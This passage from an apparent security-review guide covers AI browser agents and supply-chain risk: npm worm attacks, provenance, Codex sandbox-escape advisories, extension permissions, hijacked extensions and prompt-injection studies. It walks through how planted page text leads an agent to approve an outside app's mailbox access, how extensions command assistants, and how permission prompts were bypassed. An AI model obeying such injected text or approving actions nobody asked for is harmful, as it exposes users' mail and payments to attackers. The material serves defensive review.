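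The worm's code became public on 12 May, so stopping TeamPCP would no longer stop others from using it. On 27 August, *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reported that Australian authorities had charged two alleged members after attacks that exposed more than 500,000 credentials. A day later, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) described ten more malicious package versions. In October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified credential-stealing malware in a developer package from Tensorlake.

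### What inventories and signed builds can prove

Two kinds of evidence are supposed to help against such attacks. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions. Provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package.

An inventory is most useful on the day after an attack. With one for each product, the invoice company could have checked its tools against Wiz's list on 12 May without waiting for three vendors to reply. But an accurate inventory would have listed a malicious TanStack version without marking it as malicious. An inventory can also miss code that a package downloads later. The malicious Guardrails AI package contained only 13 new lines, which downloaded the credential stealer from a website, so an inventory of the package would have omitted the stealer.

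Provenance was less useful in the TanStack case, because the malicious packages carried valid statements. The attackers had used a genuine token inside TanStack's own release process, so the statements correctly named its repository and workflow. StepSecurity, a firm that analysed the attack, told Infosecurity Magazine that provenance identifies the process that built a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The same weakness has appeared since. All ten versions in Socket's August report had valid provenance, as did a compromised package that *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described in September.

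Provenance is worth having because it stops a common attack, in which someone uploads a fake package under a name similar to the real one. The attacker cannot produce a valid statement that the package came from the real project's repository.

How much more it proves depends on the build system. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, grades these systems by level. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials. StepSecurity and others described the TanStack packages as Level 3. However, SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that npm's own provenance reaches only Level 2, and argues that a true Level 3 system would have blocked this attack.

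The SLSA project is defending its own standard, but its argument is sound on this point because the attackers needed both the shared cache and the exposed token. The project acknowledges that Level 3 would not help against a malicious change that a maintainer had accepted into the source code, and it recommends separate evidence that someone reviewed each change.

A reviewer can therefore ask which level the vendor's build system meets, who checked, and whether the vendor gets an alert when a failed build publishes something. Both TanStack runs that released malware ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that monitoring for failed runs that publish would have caught the attack within minutes.

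A waiting period for new packages is a cruder defence, and it suits this attack well. OpenAI had begun configuring its computers to refuse newly published packages, but the two affected devices did not yet have the setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. NHS England's *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages* likewise advised developers to pin packages to known good versions and consider delaying new ones. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through.

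### How to read a vendor's record of fixes

Every vendor ships flaws, so a long list of advisories may only mean that researchers examine the product closely. The dates are more revealing, so a reviewer should note when each flaw was reported, when the vendor confirmed it and when customers could install a fix. The reviewer should also note whether the vendor first rejected the report.

In one of several well-documented cases involving OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes and runs code, researchers found that a malicious code repository could let JavaScript escape the Codex sandbox. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 24 February 2026 (ZDI-26-305, *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability*, 2026). OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, then rejected the report a week later as outside the scope of its bug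 bounty, under which it pays for reports.

Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted no payment and asked for a fix date. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The advisory came out on 28 April, 63 days after the report, with no fix. The only precaution it suggested was restricting use of the product.

Two later Codex flaws had a better outcome, since the advisories for both say that OpenAI has issued an update. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex passed information to Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw involving configuration files. Either could let an attacker run code if the user opened a malicious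 folder.

| Codex flaw | Reported | Published | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDI-26-305, sandbox escape | 24 February 2026 | 28 April 2026, after 63 days | No fix listed as of June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-19591, Git commands | 2 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, after 100 days | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-19593, configuration files | 2 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, after 100 days | Fixed |

The 100 days are an upper limit on the repair time, because the advisories do not date the updates. The 63 days measure time to publication, not repair, so they do not show a faster fix. A buyer in December 2026 should treat ZDI-26-305 as open until OpenAI names the version that fixed it. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* gives this information for an older sandbox flaw, listing versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and 0.39.0 as repaired.

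A flaw outside a bug bounty's scope can still harm a customer, because the scope only determines what the vendor will pay for. OpenAI's other reason for the rejection, that the default product did not include the flaw, is better if true. It would reassure a company that uses Codex with default settings, but not one that had switched on the affected part. The reviewer should ask which feature contains the flaw, whether the company uses it, and how to turn it off.

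Three cases are too few to rank OpenAI against its competitors, but they suggest that it fixes the flaws it accepts as its own, and that arguing over whether a flaw qualifies can take weeks. In the Dispatch case, Anthropic took five months to tell the researchers that it would retire the feature.

The date a vendor fixes a flaw may also differ from the date the customer's own software is fixed. For the Java4Shell flaw, UiPath protected its cloud service, but some customers who ran its Automation Suite on their own systems had to follow manual instructions. For a flaw in Brotli, a compression program, UiPath listed the fixed versions of its robot and control-server software separately. The invoice company should look up the edition it runs and count the days until its own robot had the fix.

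### Contract terms worth insisting on

A vendor's questionnaire answers describe it only at the time it replied, so the buyer has to rely on the contract for what happens afterwards. Five terms are worth negotiating hard for.

- Notice of new permissions. The vendor tells the customer, perhaps 30 days ahead, before a release that can read, change or send more than the current one. The term should cover changes to the model and new subcontractors, and let the customer leave without penalty if it objects. Browsers can update extensions automatically, so a notice that arrives with the update is too late.
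- The right to test. Many service terms forbid attacks on the vendor's systems, which could make the company's own security tests a breach of contract. Written permission should cover hostile inputs and escape attempts in the customer's own account, and allow the customer to share results with its auditors.
- Version pinning. The customer can stay on a version it has tested, for a stated period, and still get urgent security fixes. For a hosted model, this means a dated model version and a retirement date. Without it, the agent that passed the tests in March may not be the agent paying invoices in June.
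- Deletion. The vendor deletes prompts, files, screenshots and logs by a fixed deadline when the contract ends, and on request before then. The duty should extend to backups and subcontractors. The customer should export the logs it needs first.
- Help in an incident. The vendor gives notice within a set number of hours, names the affected versions, supplies the relevant logs and says which credentials to replace.

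The event that starts the notice period matters as much as the number of hours allowed. Grafana Labs' attacker began copying repositories on 14 May, and the company confirmed the compromise on 16 May. Under a contract that allowed 72 hours from confirmation, a customer might have heard nothing until 19 May. A better clause starts the period when the vendor has reason to suspect that credentials or data have been exposed. Grafana Labs already had reason to suspect this when it first replaced its credentials.

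Practical help from a vendor can matter as much as speed. On some developers' machines, Mini Shai-Hulud installed a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and tried to delete the user's files if the token stopped working. Replacing credentials immediately, which is the usual advice, could have set off the deletion. Wiz told its readers to remove the program before replacing credentials. A customer needs such instructions from its vendor in the first hours.

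A company that handles 400 invoices a month will probably not persuade a large AI vendor to rewrite its standard terms. It may have more success with a smaller supplier, or by choosing a business plan that already includes some of the terms it wants. Where a vendor refuses, the company can sometimes get a similar result itself. If it cannot pin the model, for example, it can repeat its tests on a schedule and keep the robot's payment limits low. If it cannot get prompt deletion, it can give the agent the separate invoice mailbox to keep payroll messages from the vendor. If the company cannot make up for a missing term, the reviewer should record the gap as residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the agreed controls are in place, and name the manager who accepted it.

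## Reviewing a browser extension as software

A browser extension is a compressed folder of files that anyone can open, so a reviewer can check what it is able to do as well as what the contract allows the vendor to do with it. This check is needed because the developer might be hostile, or a criminal might take over an honest developer's account. An attacker can also misuse a sound extension by putting hostile text in a web page, but that problem needs different controls.

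### The parts of an extension

Chrome, Edge and other browsers based on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, share one extension format. Every extension contains a manifest, a short file that lists its name, version and the permissions it needs. The browser enforces the permissions, so code that tries to read cookies without the cookie permission gets an error.

An extension's content scripts run inside web pages and can read and change whatever a page displays, including what the user types. In the invoice agent, a content script would read the list of invoices on a supplier's portal and fill in the portal's forms. Background code runs outside any page. It starts when something happens in the browser, such as a tab opening, and can use functions that web pages can't, such as managing downloads. In an agent's extension, background code usually also connects to the vendor's server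 and passes the model's commands to the content scripts.

Native messaging lets an extension communicate with an ordinary program on the computer. The browser confines extensions, but the program runs with the user's rights, so it can open any file the user can. An extension can't install this program. Somebody has to run an installer, which registers the program with the browser and lists the extensions that may contact it. The reviewer should inspect that list and review the program as separate desktop software.

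In November 2025, SquareX, a browser security firm, claimed that an extension in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could similarly run programs on the user's computer. In a demonstration, SquareX launched ransomware this way, but only after installing a fake copy of a Comet extension. SquareX admitted, according to SecurityWeek, that a real attacker would have to hijack the extension or get into Perplexity's systems. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, Perplexity called the report "entirely false" because the demonstration needed developer mode switched on and a person to do the work. SquareX also said the Perplexity site could trigger the extension to run programs. Perplexity's objections weaken the demonstration, but they don't explain what would happen if somebody broke into that site. A reviewer should put that question to any vendor whose extension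 can start programs.

### A manifest line by line

Suppose the invoice agent's extension arrives with this invented manifest:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Invoice Assistant",
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["https://*/*"], "js": ["page.js"] }
  ],
  "host_permissions": ["https://*/*"],
  "permissions": [
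    "storage", "downloads", "scripting", "tabs", "cookies",
    "debugger", "declarativeNetRequest", "nativeMessaging"
  ]
}
```

The first three lines give the format, the name and the version, which the reviewer should record. The other lines determine what the extension can do.

| Entry | What it allows | Narrower choice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | Runs background.js when browser events occur, even with no portal open | None needed | Accept |
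| content_scripts | Puts page.js into every secure web page the clerk opens | Name the webmail site and the supplier portals | Refuse for all sites |
| host_permissions | Lets the extension read and change those pages, and send requests to the sites using the clerk's logins | The same named sites, or "activeTab", which covers one tab after the clerk clicks the extension's button | Refuse for all sites |
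| storage | Saves the extension's own settings | None needed | Accept |
| downloads | Starts and manages downloads | The clerk saves each invoice by hand | Accept |
| scripting | Inserts further code into permitted pages at any time | Only the scripts listed under content_scripts | Accept on named sites |
| tabs | Reads the address and title of every open tab | Drop it, since access to a named site already covers that site's tabs | Refuse |
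| cookies | Reads and changes cookies on permitted sites, including login cookies | Drop it | Refuse |
| debugger | Controls a tab through the browser's developer tools | Content scripts that click and type | Strong reason needed |
| declarativeNetRequest | Blocks, redirects or alters web traffic | A variant that works only on permitted sites | Refuse |
| nativeMessaging | Exchanges messages with programs on the computer | Download the file to a folder that the sandbox reads | Strong reason needed |

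Vendors of general-purpose agents request access to all sites because they can't know where a customer will send the agent. The invoice company's agent needs only the webmail site and the portals of at most 60 suppliers, so an administrator can list those sites and add new suppliers as they join. With access to every site, the extension could also read the company's bank and payroll pages. The "activeTab" permission is narrower still, but it is impractical for an agent because the clerk would have to click again for each tab and each new site.

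A login cookie is data that a website uses to recognise someone who has already signed in. An attacker who copies it can often use the account from another computer without a password or a second login step. The invoice agent works in pages where the clerk has already signed in, so it never has to handle the cookies itself.

Debugger access is harder to judge. A vendor may have a good reason to request it, because some websites ignore the simulated clicks that content scripts produce, and an extension with debugger access can produce clicks that look like a person's. The reviewer can ask which portal fails without it. But debugger access also lets the extension read a page's traffic and cookies, so refusing the cookie permission achieves very little if debugger access is granted.

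Ad blockers have a legitimate reason to change network requests, but an invoice agent has no obvious reason to do so. An extension that alters traffic can remove the security rules that websites send with their pages, such as which scripts may run there. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes extensions for Chrome and Edge that disabled security controls, inserted malicious code and stole saved logins. Some of them were well known, and TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) credits the discovery to the security firm Socket.

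An extension with few permissions can still do serious harm. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a malicious extension that had only clipboard access, a content script on ChatGPT's page and a connection to the attacker's server. It altered the code ChatGPT wrote for users to add security flaws, and 10 of 13 participants, all with experience in programming and security, did not notice. The sample was small, and a flaw in code may be harder to spot than a changed account number. But even with the shortest possible manifest, the invoice extension will be able to alter text on the portals where it works, which is another reason to let the robot pay only into bank accounts already on file.

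### How AI extensions compare with others

LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than a million devices at companies that use LayerX's product. It compares AI extensions with all extensions on those devices:

| Share of extensions that | All extensions | AI extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Have a publicly recorded vulnerability (CVE) | 10.8% | 16.3% |
| Request access to cookies | 6.7% | 18.2% |
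| Request scripting | 15.4% | 41.9% |
| Request access to tabs | 19.9% | 39.4% |
| Changed their permissions in the past 12 months | 4.3% | 25% |
| Have had no update for over a year | 40.0% | 22.4% |

LayerX sells browser security, and its report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The report's summary also contains an error in LayerX's favour. It gives AI extensions as 60% more likely to have a recorded vulnerability, but the report's figures work out at 51%. LayerX's customers are also not a random sample of companies, since they have all bought a product for controlling extensions.

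AI extensions request high or critical permissions about as often as browser extensions in general. LayerX puts the share at 73% for AI extensions and about 75% for all extensions. It also found AI extensions less than half as likely to request permissions in the critical group (16% against 34%). Gomez (2026) warns in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that nearly 75% of AI extensions request high or critical permissions, but that figure doesn't set them apart from other extensions. Gomez writes for Akamai, which has acquired LayerX.

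The figure on changed permissions is the most useful one for a reviewer. AI extensions are newer and their developers are still adding features, which may explain much of the gap. Whatever the cause, if a quarter of AI extensions change their permissions within a year, the reviewer should expect to read the manifest more than once.

### What an update can change overnight

Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, often within hours of release. When an update needs a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But a malicious update can do a lot of harm with permissions the extension already has, which trigger no new warning. If an administrator has force-installed the extension through company policy, Chrome also grants any later permissions without asking the user.

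Cyberhaven, which sells protection against data leaks, lost control of its extension this way. On 24 December 2024 an employee fell for a phishing email that gave an attacker access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. According to TechNadu's *16 Chrome Extensions Put Over 600,000 Users at Risk of Data Theft*, the campaign's emails impersonated the store's developer support and threatened to remove the recipient's extension over a policy violation. A link led the recipient to authorise an app called "Privacy Policy Extension", which let the attackers upload malicious versions of the extension. The store approved these versions after its standard checks.

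Browsers with automatic updates installed the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, 24.10.4. RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that it sent cookies, session tokens and other user data to the attacker. According to WinCert's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension breached*, the code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December until 02:50 UTC the next day, and Cyberhaven's staff discovered it after about 22 hours. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton later examined the malicious version and confirmed the company's account of it. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) counted at least 36 compromised extensions in the broader campaign, with about 2.6 million users.

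A reviewer who approved Cyberhaven's extension on 23 December would have been right to do so, since the extension was not yet malicious and its publisher was a security company. Delaying every new version by two days would have kept out the later malicious version, which was active for only 25 hours.

A delay would not have stopped the impostor AI extensions that made the news in January 2026, because they were malicious from the start. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) names the two main ones, which posed as assistants for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude. The larger had 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google. Underhill's *900K Users Hit as Malicious Chrome Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Chats* (2026) quotes the security firm OX Security as saying that the extensions asked users to share anonymous analytics, then took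 entire conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

Microsoft found activity from these extensions at more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions also collected the full addresses of the pages people visited, including those on internal company sites. Users could switch off the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. A reviewer's check of that setting at approval would therefore have been out of date a few weeks later. Microsoft also saw AI browsers download the extensions without the user's explicit approval, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing. A company therefore can't rely on telling staff to be careful, because an agent may install an extension too.

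*Malicious Perplexity Chrome Extension Intercepted Searches and Address Bar Input* (The Hacker News, June 2026) described a later case of impersonation, in which a fake Perplexity extension sent every character typed into the address bar through an attacker's server. Google removed the extension from its store after Microsoft reported it.

Store approval, a badge and a large number of users are thus weak evidence. The extension's identifier, a fixed string of 32 letters, is a better way to tell a product from its imitators. The reviewer should get the identifier from the vendor's own website and approve the extension by identifier rather than by name. This check would not have helped against the Cyberhaven attack, because a hijacked extension keeps its identifier.

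### The other extensions in the browser

Even if the invoice agent's extension is free of malicious code, narrow in scope and up to date, another extension in the same browser may be able to command it. Weizman, who found the Claude Dispatch flaw, demonstrated this in five products and called the attack BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported the attack on 16 September.

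In all five products, the AI model runs on the vendor's servers, and a component in the browser carries out its commands. That component accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Weizman's extension needed one permission to change web pages and another, declarativeNetRequest, to change network traffic. It used them to put its own code into the trusted page, and the component then carried out the extension's commands as if they came from the vendor.

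According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this counted as a flaw in Chrome because the browser had failed to keep extensions away from Gemini's page in the side panel. Browsers deliberately let extensions alter web pages, and altering Gemini's page in an ordinary tab gives an extension no special powers. In the side panel, though, Chrome gives the same page access to files, the camera and the microphone. The user only had to open Gemini for the attack to work.

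| Product | What the attack reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | Ask Perplexity |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | Edge 150.0.4078.48, 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | Ask Opera |
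| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | Ask Anthropic |

Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports patches from Google and Microsoft but only bounties from the other vendors. *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026), from the Japanese software news site 窓の杜, also lists Chrome and Edge as fixed. The other three products count as unpatched until their vendors name a fixed version.

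The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE number and are based on the account of Weizman's employer, Forever Security. The bounties are some evidence that the vendors accepted the reports. Nobody has reported a real attack. An attacker would first have to get an extension into the victim's browser, but the impostor extensions suggest that this is not very difficult.

For the invoice company, it is worse for an attacker to control the agent than to access files. In one demonstration that Trent describes, the hijacked agent summarised the user's emails and sent them out. The invoice agent can also start the payment robot. The severity scores would mislead this company because the Edge flaw, which gave an attacker control of the agent, scored only 4.2 out of 10, while the Chrome flaw scored 8.8.

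BragJack required permissions that a careful reviewer would notice, but other attacks don't. According to AI Central's *open sesame*, LayerX showed that an extension with no declared permissions could instruct Claude in Chrome to find a file marked "Top Secret" in Google Drive, share it with an outsider and delete the evidence. An extension without declared permissions can still run scripts in pages through the content_scripts entry in its manifest. Anthropic added permission prompts for sensitive actions on 6 May 2026. Within three hours, LayerX bypassed them by forcing Claude in Chrome into a mode that acts without asking.

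Two months later, *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a few lines of JavaScript could still push Claude into tasks involving Gmail and calendars. Other companies' assistants have had the same weakness. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that, in LayerX's tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, any extension able to run scripts in an assistant's page could read what the user typed there and add instructions.

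The review therefore has to cover every extension in the browser where the agent works. This is a lot of work in an ordinary browser. LayerX found that more than a quarter of users in small and medium-sized organisations have over ten extensions. For each one, the reviewer should check whether it can change the page where the agent gets its instructions, as the clerk's grammar checker probably can.

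### The administrator's choices and their costs

An administrator can control extensions through the browser's management policies, which apply to every browser the company manages but not to those on employees' home computers.

The obvious first step is an allowlist, with which the administrator blocks all extensions except approved ones, listed by identifier. This keeps out impostor extensions, whether a person or an agent tries to install them. However, staff lose extensions they like, and someone has to answer their requests for new ones. An allowlist also gives no protection when a criminal takes over an approved extension.

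A company can block a permission for all extensions at once. Chrome then won't install or run any extension that requires it. If the company blocks the debugger permission and the invoice extension requires it, the company has to make an exception or find another product. Blocking changes to network requests also disables many ad blockers, which keep some malicious pages away from staff, and blocking native messaging can break password managers.

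Blocking sites is more precise, because the administrator names the sites that an extension may not read or change. For the invoice extension, the company could block every site and then permit the webmail site and the supplier portals, which largely makes up for a vendor's refusal to shorten its manifest. The company could also bar all other extensions from the vendor's page that controls the agent, since the BragJack extension worked by changing such a page. This should stop similar attacks, but the administrator has to test the block, because the Chrome flaw lay in how the browser applied its limits on extensions. The lists need maintenance, and the clerk's grammar checker may stop working on some pages.

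The company can prevent overnight changes by pinning the extension to the version it has reviewed, either through the browser's management tools or by distributing its own copy. Someone then compares each new version's manifest and code with the old one's before browsers receive it. However, an old extension may stop working when the vendor changes its servers, and security fixes arrive late. For a company with a small security team, a waiting period of a few days, like the one for software packages, is a reasonable compromise, although some malicious updates go unnoticed for much longer.

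Of the five options, a separate browser profile for the agent gives the most protection for the effort. A browser can hold several profiles, each with its own logins and extensions. The company would install only the invoice extension in the agent's profile and sign in only to the supplier portals and the separate invoice mailbox. The clerk's other extensions then couldn't read or change the agent's pages.

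The clerk has to switch between two windows and may sometimes open the wrong one. The administrator should turn off synchronisation, which could copy extensions from the clerk's normal profile. Company policies may also install extensions in every profile on the computer, so the administrator should open the finished profile and check which extensions it contains. A profile does not protect against hostile software elsewhere on the computer, which can read the browser's files directly. At the Critical tier, the invoice company has good reason to give the agent its own computer account or a separate machine.

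## Limiting what an agent can do in a logged-in browser

An extension that comes from the right publisher, requests few permissions and runs in its own profile can still harm the company if the agent follows instructions that an outsider put on a page. The browser is already logged in as an employee, so sites treat the agent's actions as that employee's.

### From a supplier's page to a stranger in the inbox

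Suppose that one supplier's portal has a notes field, and that an attacker has stolen a login that can edit it. The clerk tells the agent to collect this week's invoices, and the attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes a short note in the field. It claims that invoices are on hold until the customer completes an access review, and it links to the review.
2. The extension reads the page and sends its text to the model, along with the clerk's instruction.
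3. The model takes the note for part of the job and follows the link. It opens a consent page at the company's webmail provider, where an account holder can let an outside app read their mail.
4. The agent clicks "Approve". The clerk is already signed in, so the provider doesn't ask for a password.
5. The attacker's app can now read the mailbox until somebody revokes its access, even when the browser is closed. The agent downloads the invoices and reports that it has finished.

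The attacker does not need the clerk's password, and the provider's log shows an ordinary approval by the clerk. Anyone who can read the mailbox can see what the other suppliers charge and choose a good moment to send a false notice about a new bank account.

The company could break this chain in several places. A filter might catch the note at step 2. A list of permitted sites could keep the agent away from the consent page at step 3. Using an account that can't approve apps would make the click at step 4 useless.

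### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers already keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin can't read data from a page with a different origin, so code on the supplier's portal can't read the webmail open in the next tab.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A clerk can choose to copy a sentence from an email and paste it into a portal. An agent uses the browser the same way. It reads the inbox, keeps the text in its conversation, and can later type it into the portal. The browser treats this as a signed-in user reading one page and typing in another, so it doesn't block it.

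*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text planted on one site gets an agent to leak private information from another. The agent first did an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as an inbox or a bank account, and then another on a site where the attacker had planted text asking for that information. A run counted as a leak only if the attacker received exactly the requested data.

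ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs with GPT-5.5. Perplexity's Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pages were imitations, and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand without refining them against these two browsers. Using software to refine the wording made the attacks more effective against the open-source browsers, raising the leak rate from 42% to 84% in one combination.

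The type of site also mattered. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post text. Part of the difference may be that forms are meant to collect information. A dishonest supplier that runs its own portal has the same advantages as the Google Forms attacker, since it controls the page and the page has forms to fill in.

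Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. They embedded one site inside another and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the page into a text box. It copied private data from the embedded site in every run. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the sites one after the other and neither contained hostile text.

### Agents that approve access nobody asked for

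In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested an attack very similar to the one on the invoice agent. The agents used the open-source framework Browser Use with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, and worked on a local server that treated them as a signed-in user.

In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the export and recommended "the default positive option" on the next screen. A link led to a consent page on a different origin. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide supplied a web address where the service would send the account's future billing events.

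Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. It never attempted the action in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the hostile one. The consent page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", and one version also included a request to review the details before approving. Neither the code nor the request prevented any approvals.

Hossen then added an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only one in ten succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, whose code labelled the hostile note as untrusted and which used standard consent wording. These samples are small, but they give a reviewer reason to ask any vendor that reports success with such an instruction whether its test pages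 contained clues that a real attacker would leave out.

The successful defence ran in the service, outside the model. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, such as access for a named app to a named account. It compared each request with the list and refused any the list didn't cover. In 70 attack runs, the agents sent 103 forbidden requests, and the service rejected them all. It also allowed the right action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

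The requested account has to match the authorised one exactly. In a further test, the user authorised access to one account and the page requested another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five of its runs, and the service rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs.

Hossen used one direct, clearly visible note per scenario, so the 73 out of 73 is not a general success rate. On the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs with the direct note and in none of ten with a vaguer note in small print. The server also never asked the user to sign in again before an approval, although some real services do.

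The defence also requires the outside service to receive the list and recognise that an agent is controlling the session. The invoice company can't add such a check to its webmail provider's consent page, but it can add one to the accounting system, where the list would hold suppliers' existing bank accounts. Many business webmail services let an administrator stop ordinary users from approving outside apps, which has much the same effect.

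### What the published attack success rates measure

Vendors increasingly publish attack success rates, and some are now very low. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had a 0% success rate across 129 test scenarios. The figure comes from the model's system card, the safety test report Anthropic publishes with each model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for its browser extension, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a meaningful risk.

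The table shows the browser result alongside others from the same card. The Gray Swan rows come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI companies. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | Claude Opus 5 | Many in each of 129 scenarios | Yes | Ask Anthropic | 0% |
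| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 1, then 15 | No, a fixed set of 1,130 attacks | None added | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1, then 15 | No | Any in OpenAI's public service | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Gray Swan | Muse Spark | 15 | No | Any in its public service | 16.5% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | It had practised on earlier models | None, then filters on incoming text | 0.56%, then 0.18% of attempts |

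Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it ran the comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. This difference should favour its competitors, which makes the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing. Anthropic says Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot be compared directly, because the competition that produced the attacks had used that model as a target.

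Figures from separate tests are much harder to compare, partly because they count different things, such as clicks on a hostile link, completed approvals or exact copies of private data. Success can also be measured per attempt or per scenario, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different figures from the same test. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

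Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker gets repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a computer's screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts may get them noticed. But if nobody reviews the failures, an outsider can keep trying by emailing the invoice agent every day for a year.

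The model named in a security test may not be the one that handled every request. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that a safety filter can send a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in that card's tests ran on the fallback model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A company that approves an agent because of its newest model should therefore ask which other models might read its suppliers' pages.

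These figures age quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a newer Anthropic card, from November, that has its own section on prompt injection. The reviewer should find the card for the model the agent will use and record the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, the safeguards in place and what counted as success. The reviewer can't use a percentage without these details. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

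### Attacks outside the laboratory

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that text aimed at agents now appears on live websites. This shows that people are attempting prompt injection outside the laboratory, but not how many agents have followed the injected instructions.

The best-documented successful attacks on finished products are researchers' demonstrations. In August 2025, Brave tested Comet, a competitor to its own browser, by planting instructions in a comment on a public page and asking Comet to summarise the page. According to Hossen, Comet fetched a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and posted it in reply.

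An attacker may not need hidden instructions. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. A filter that searches for instructions would find little on a scam page like this. The invoice agent could have the same problem with a false invoice whose only instruction is the usual request to pay.

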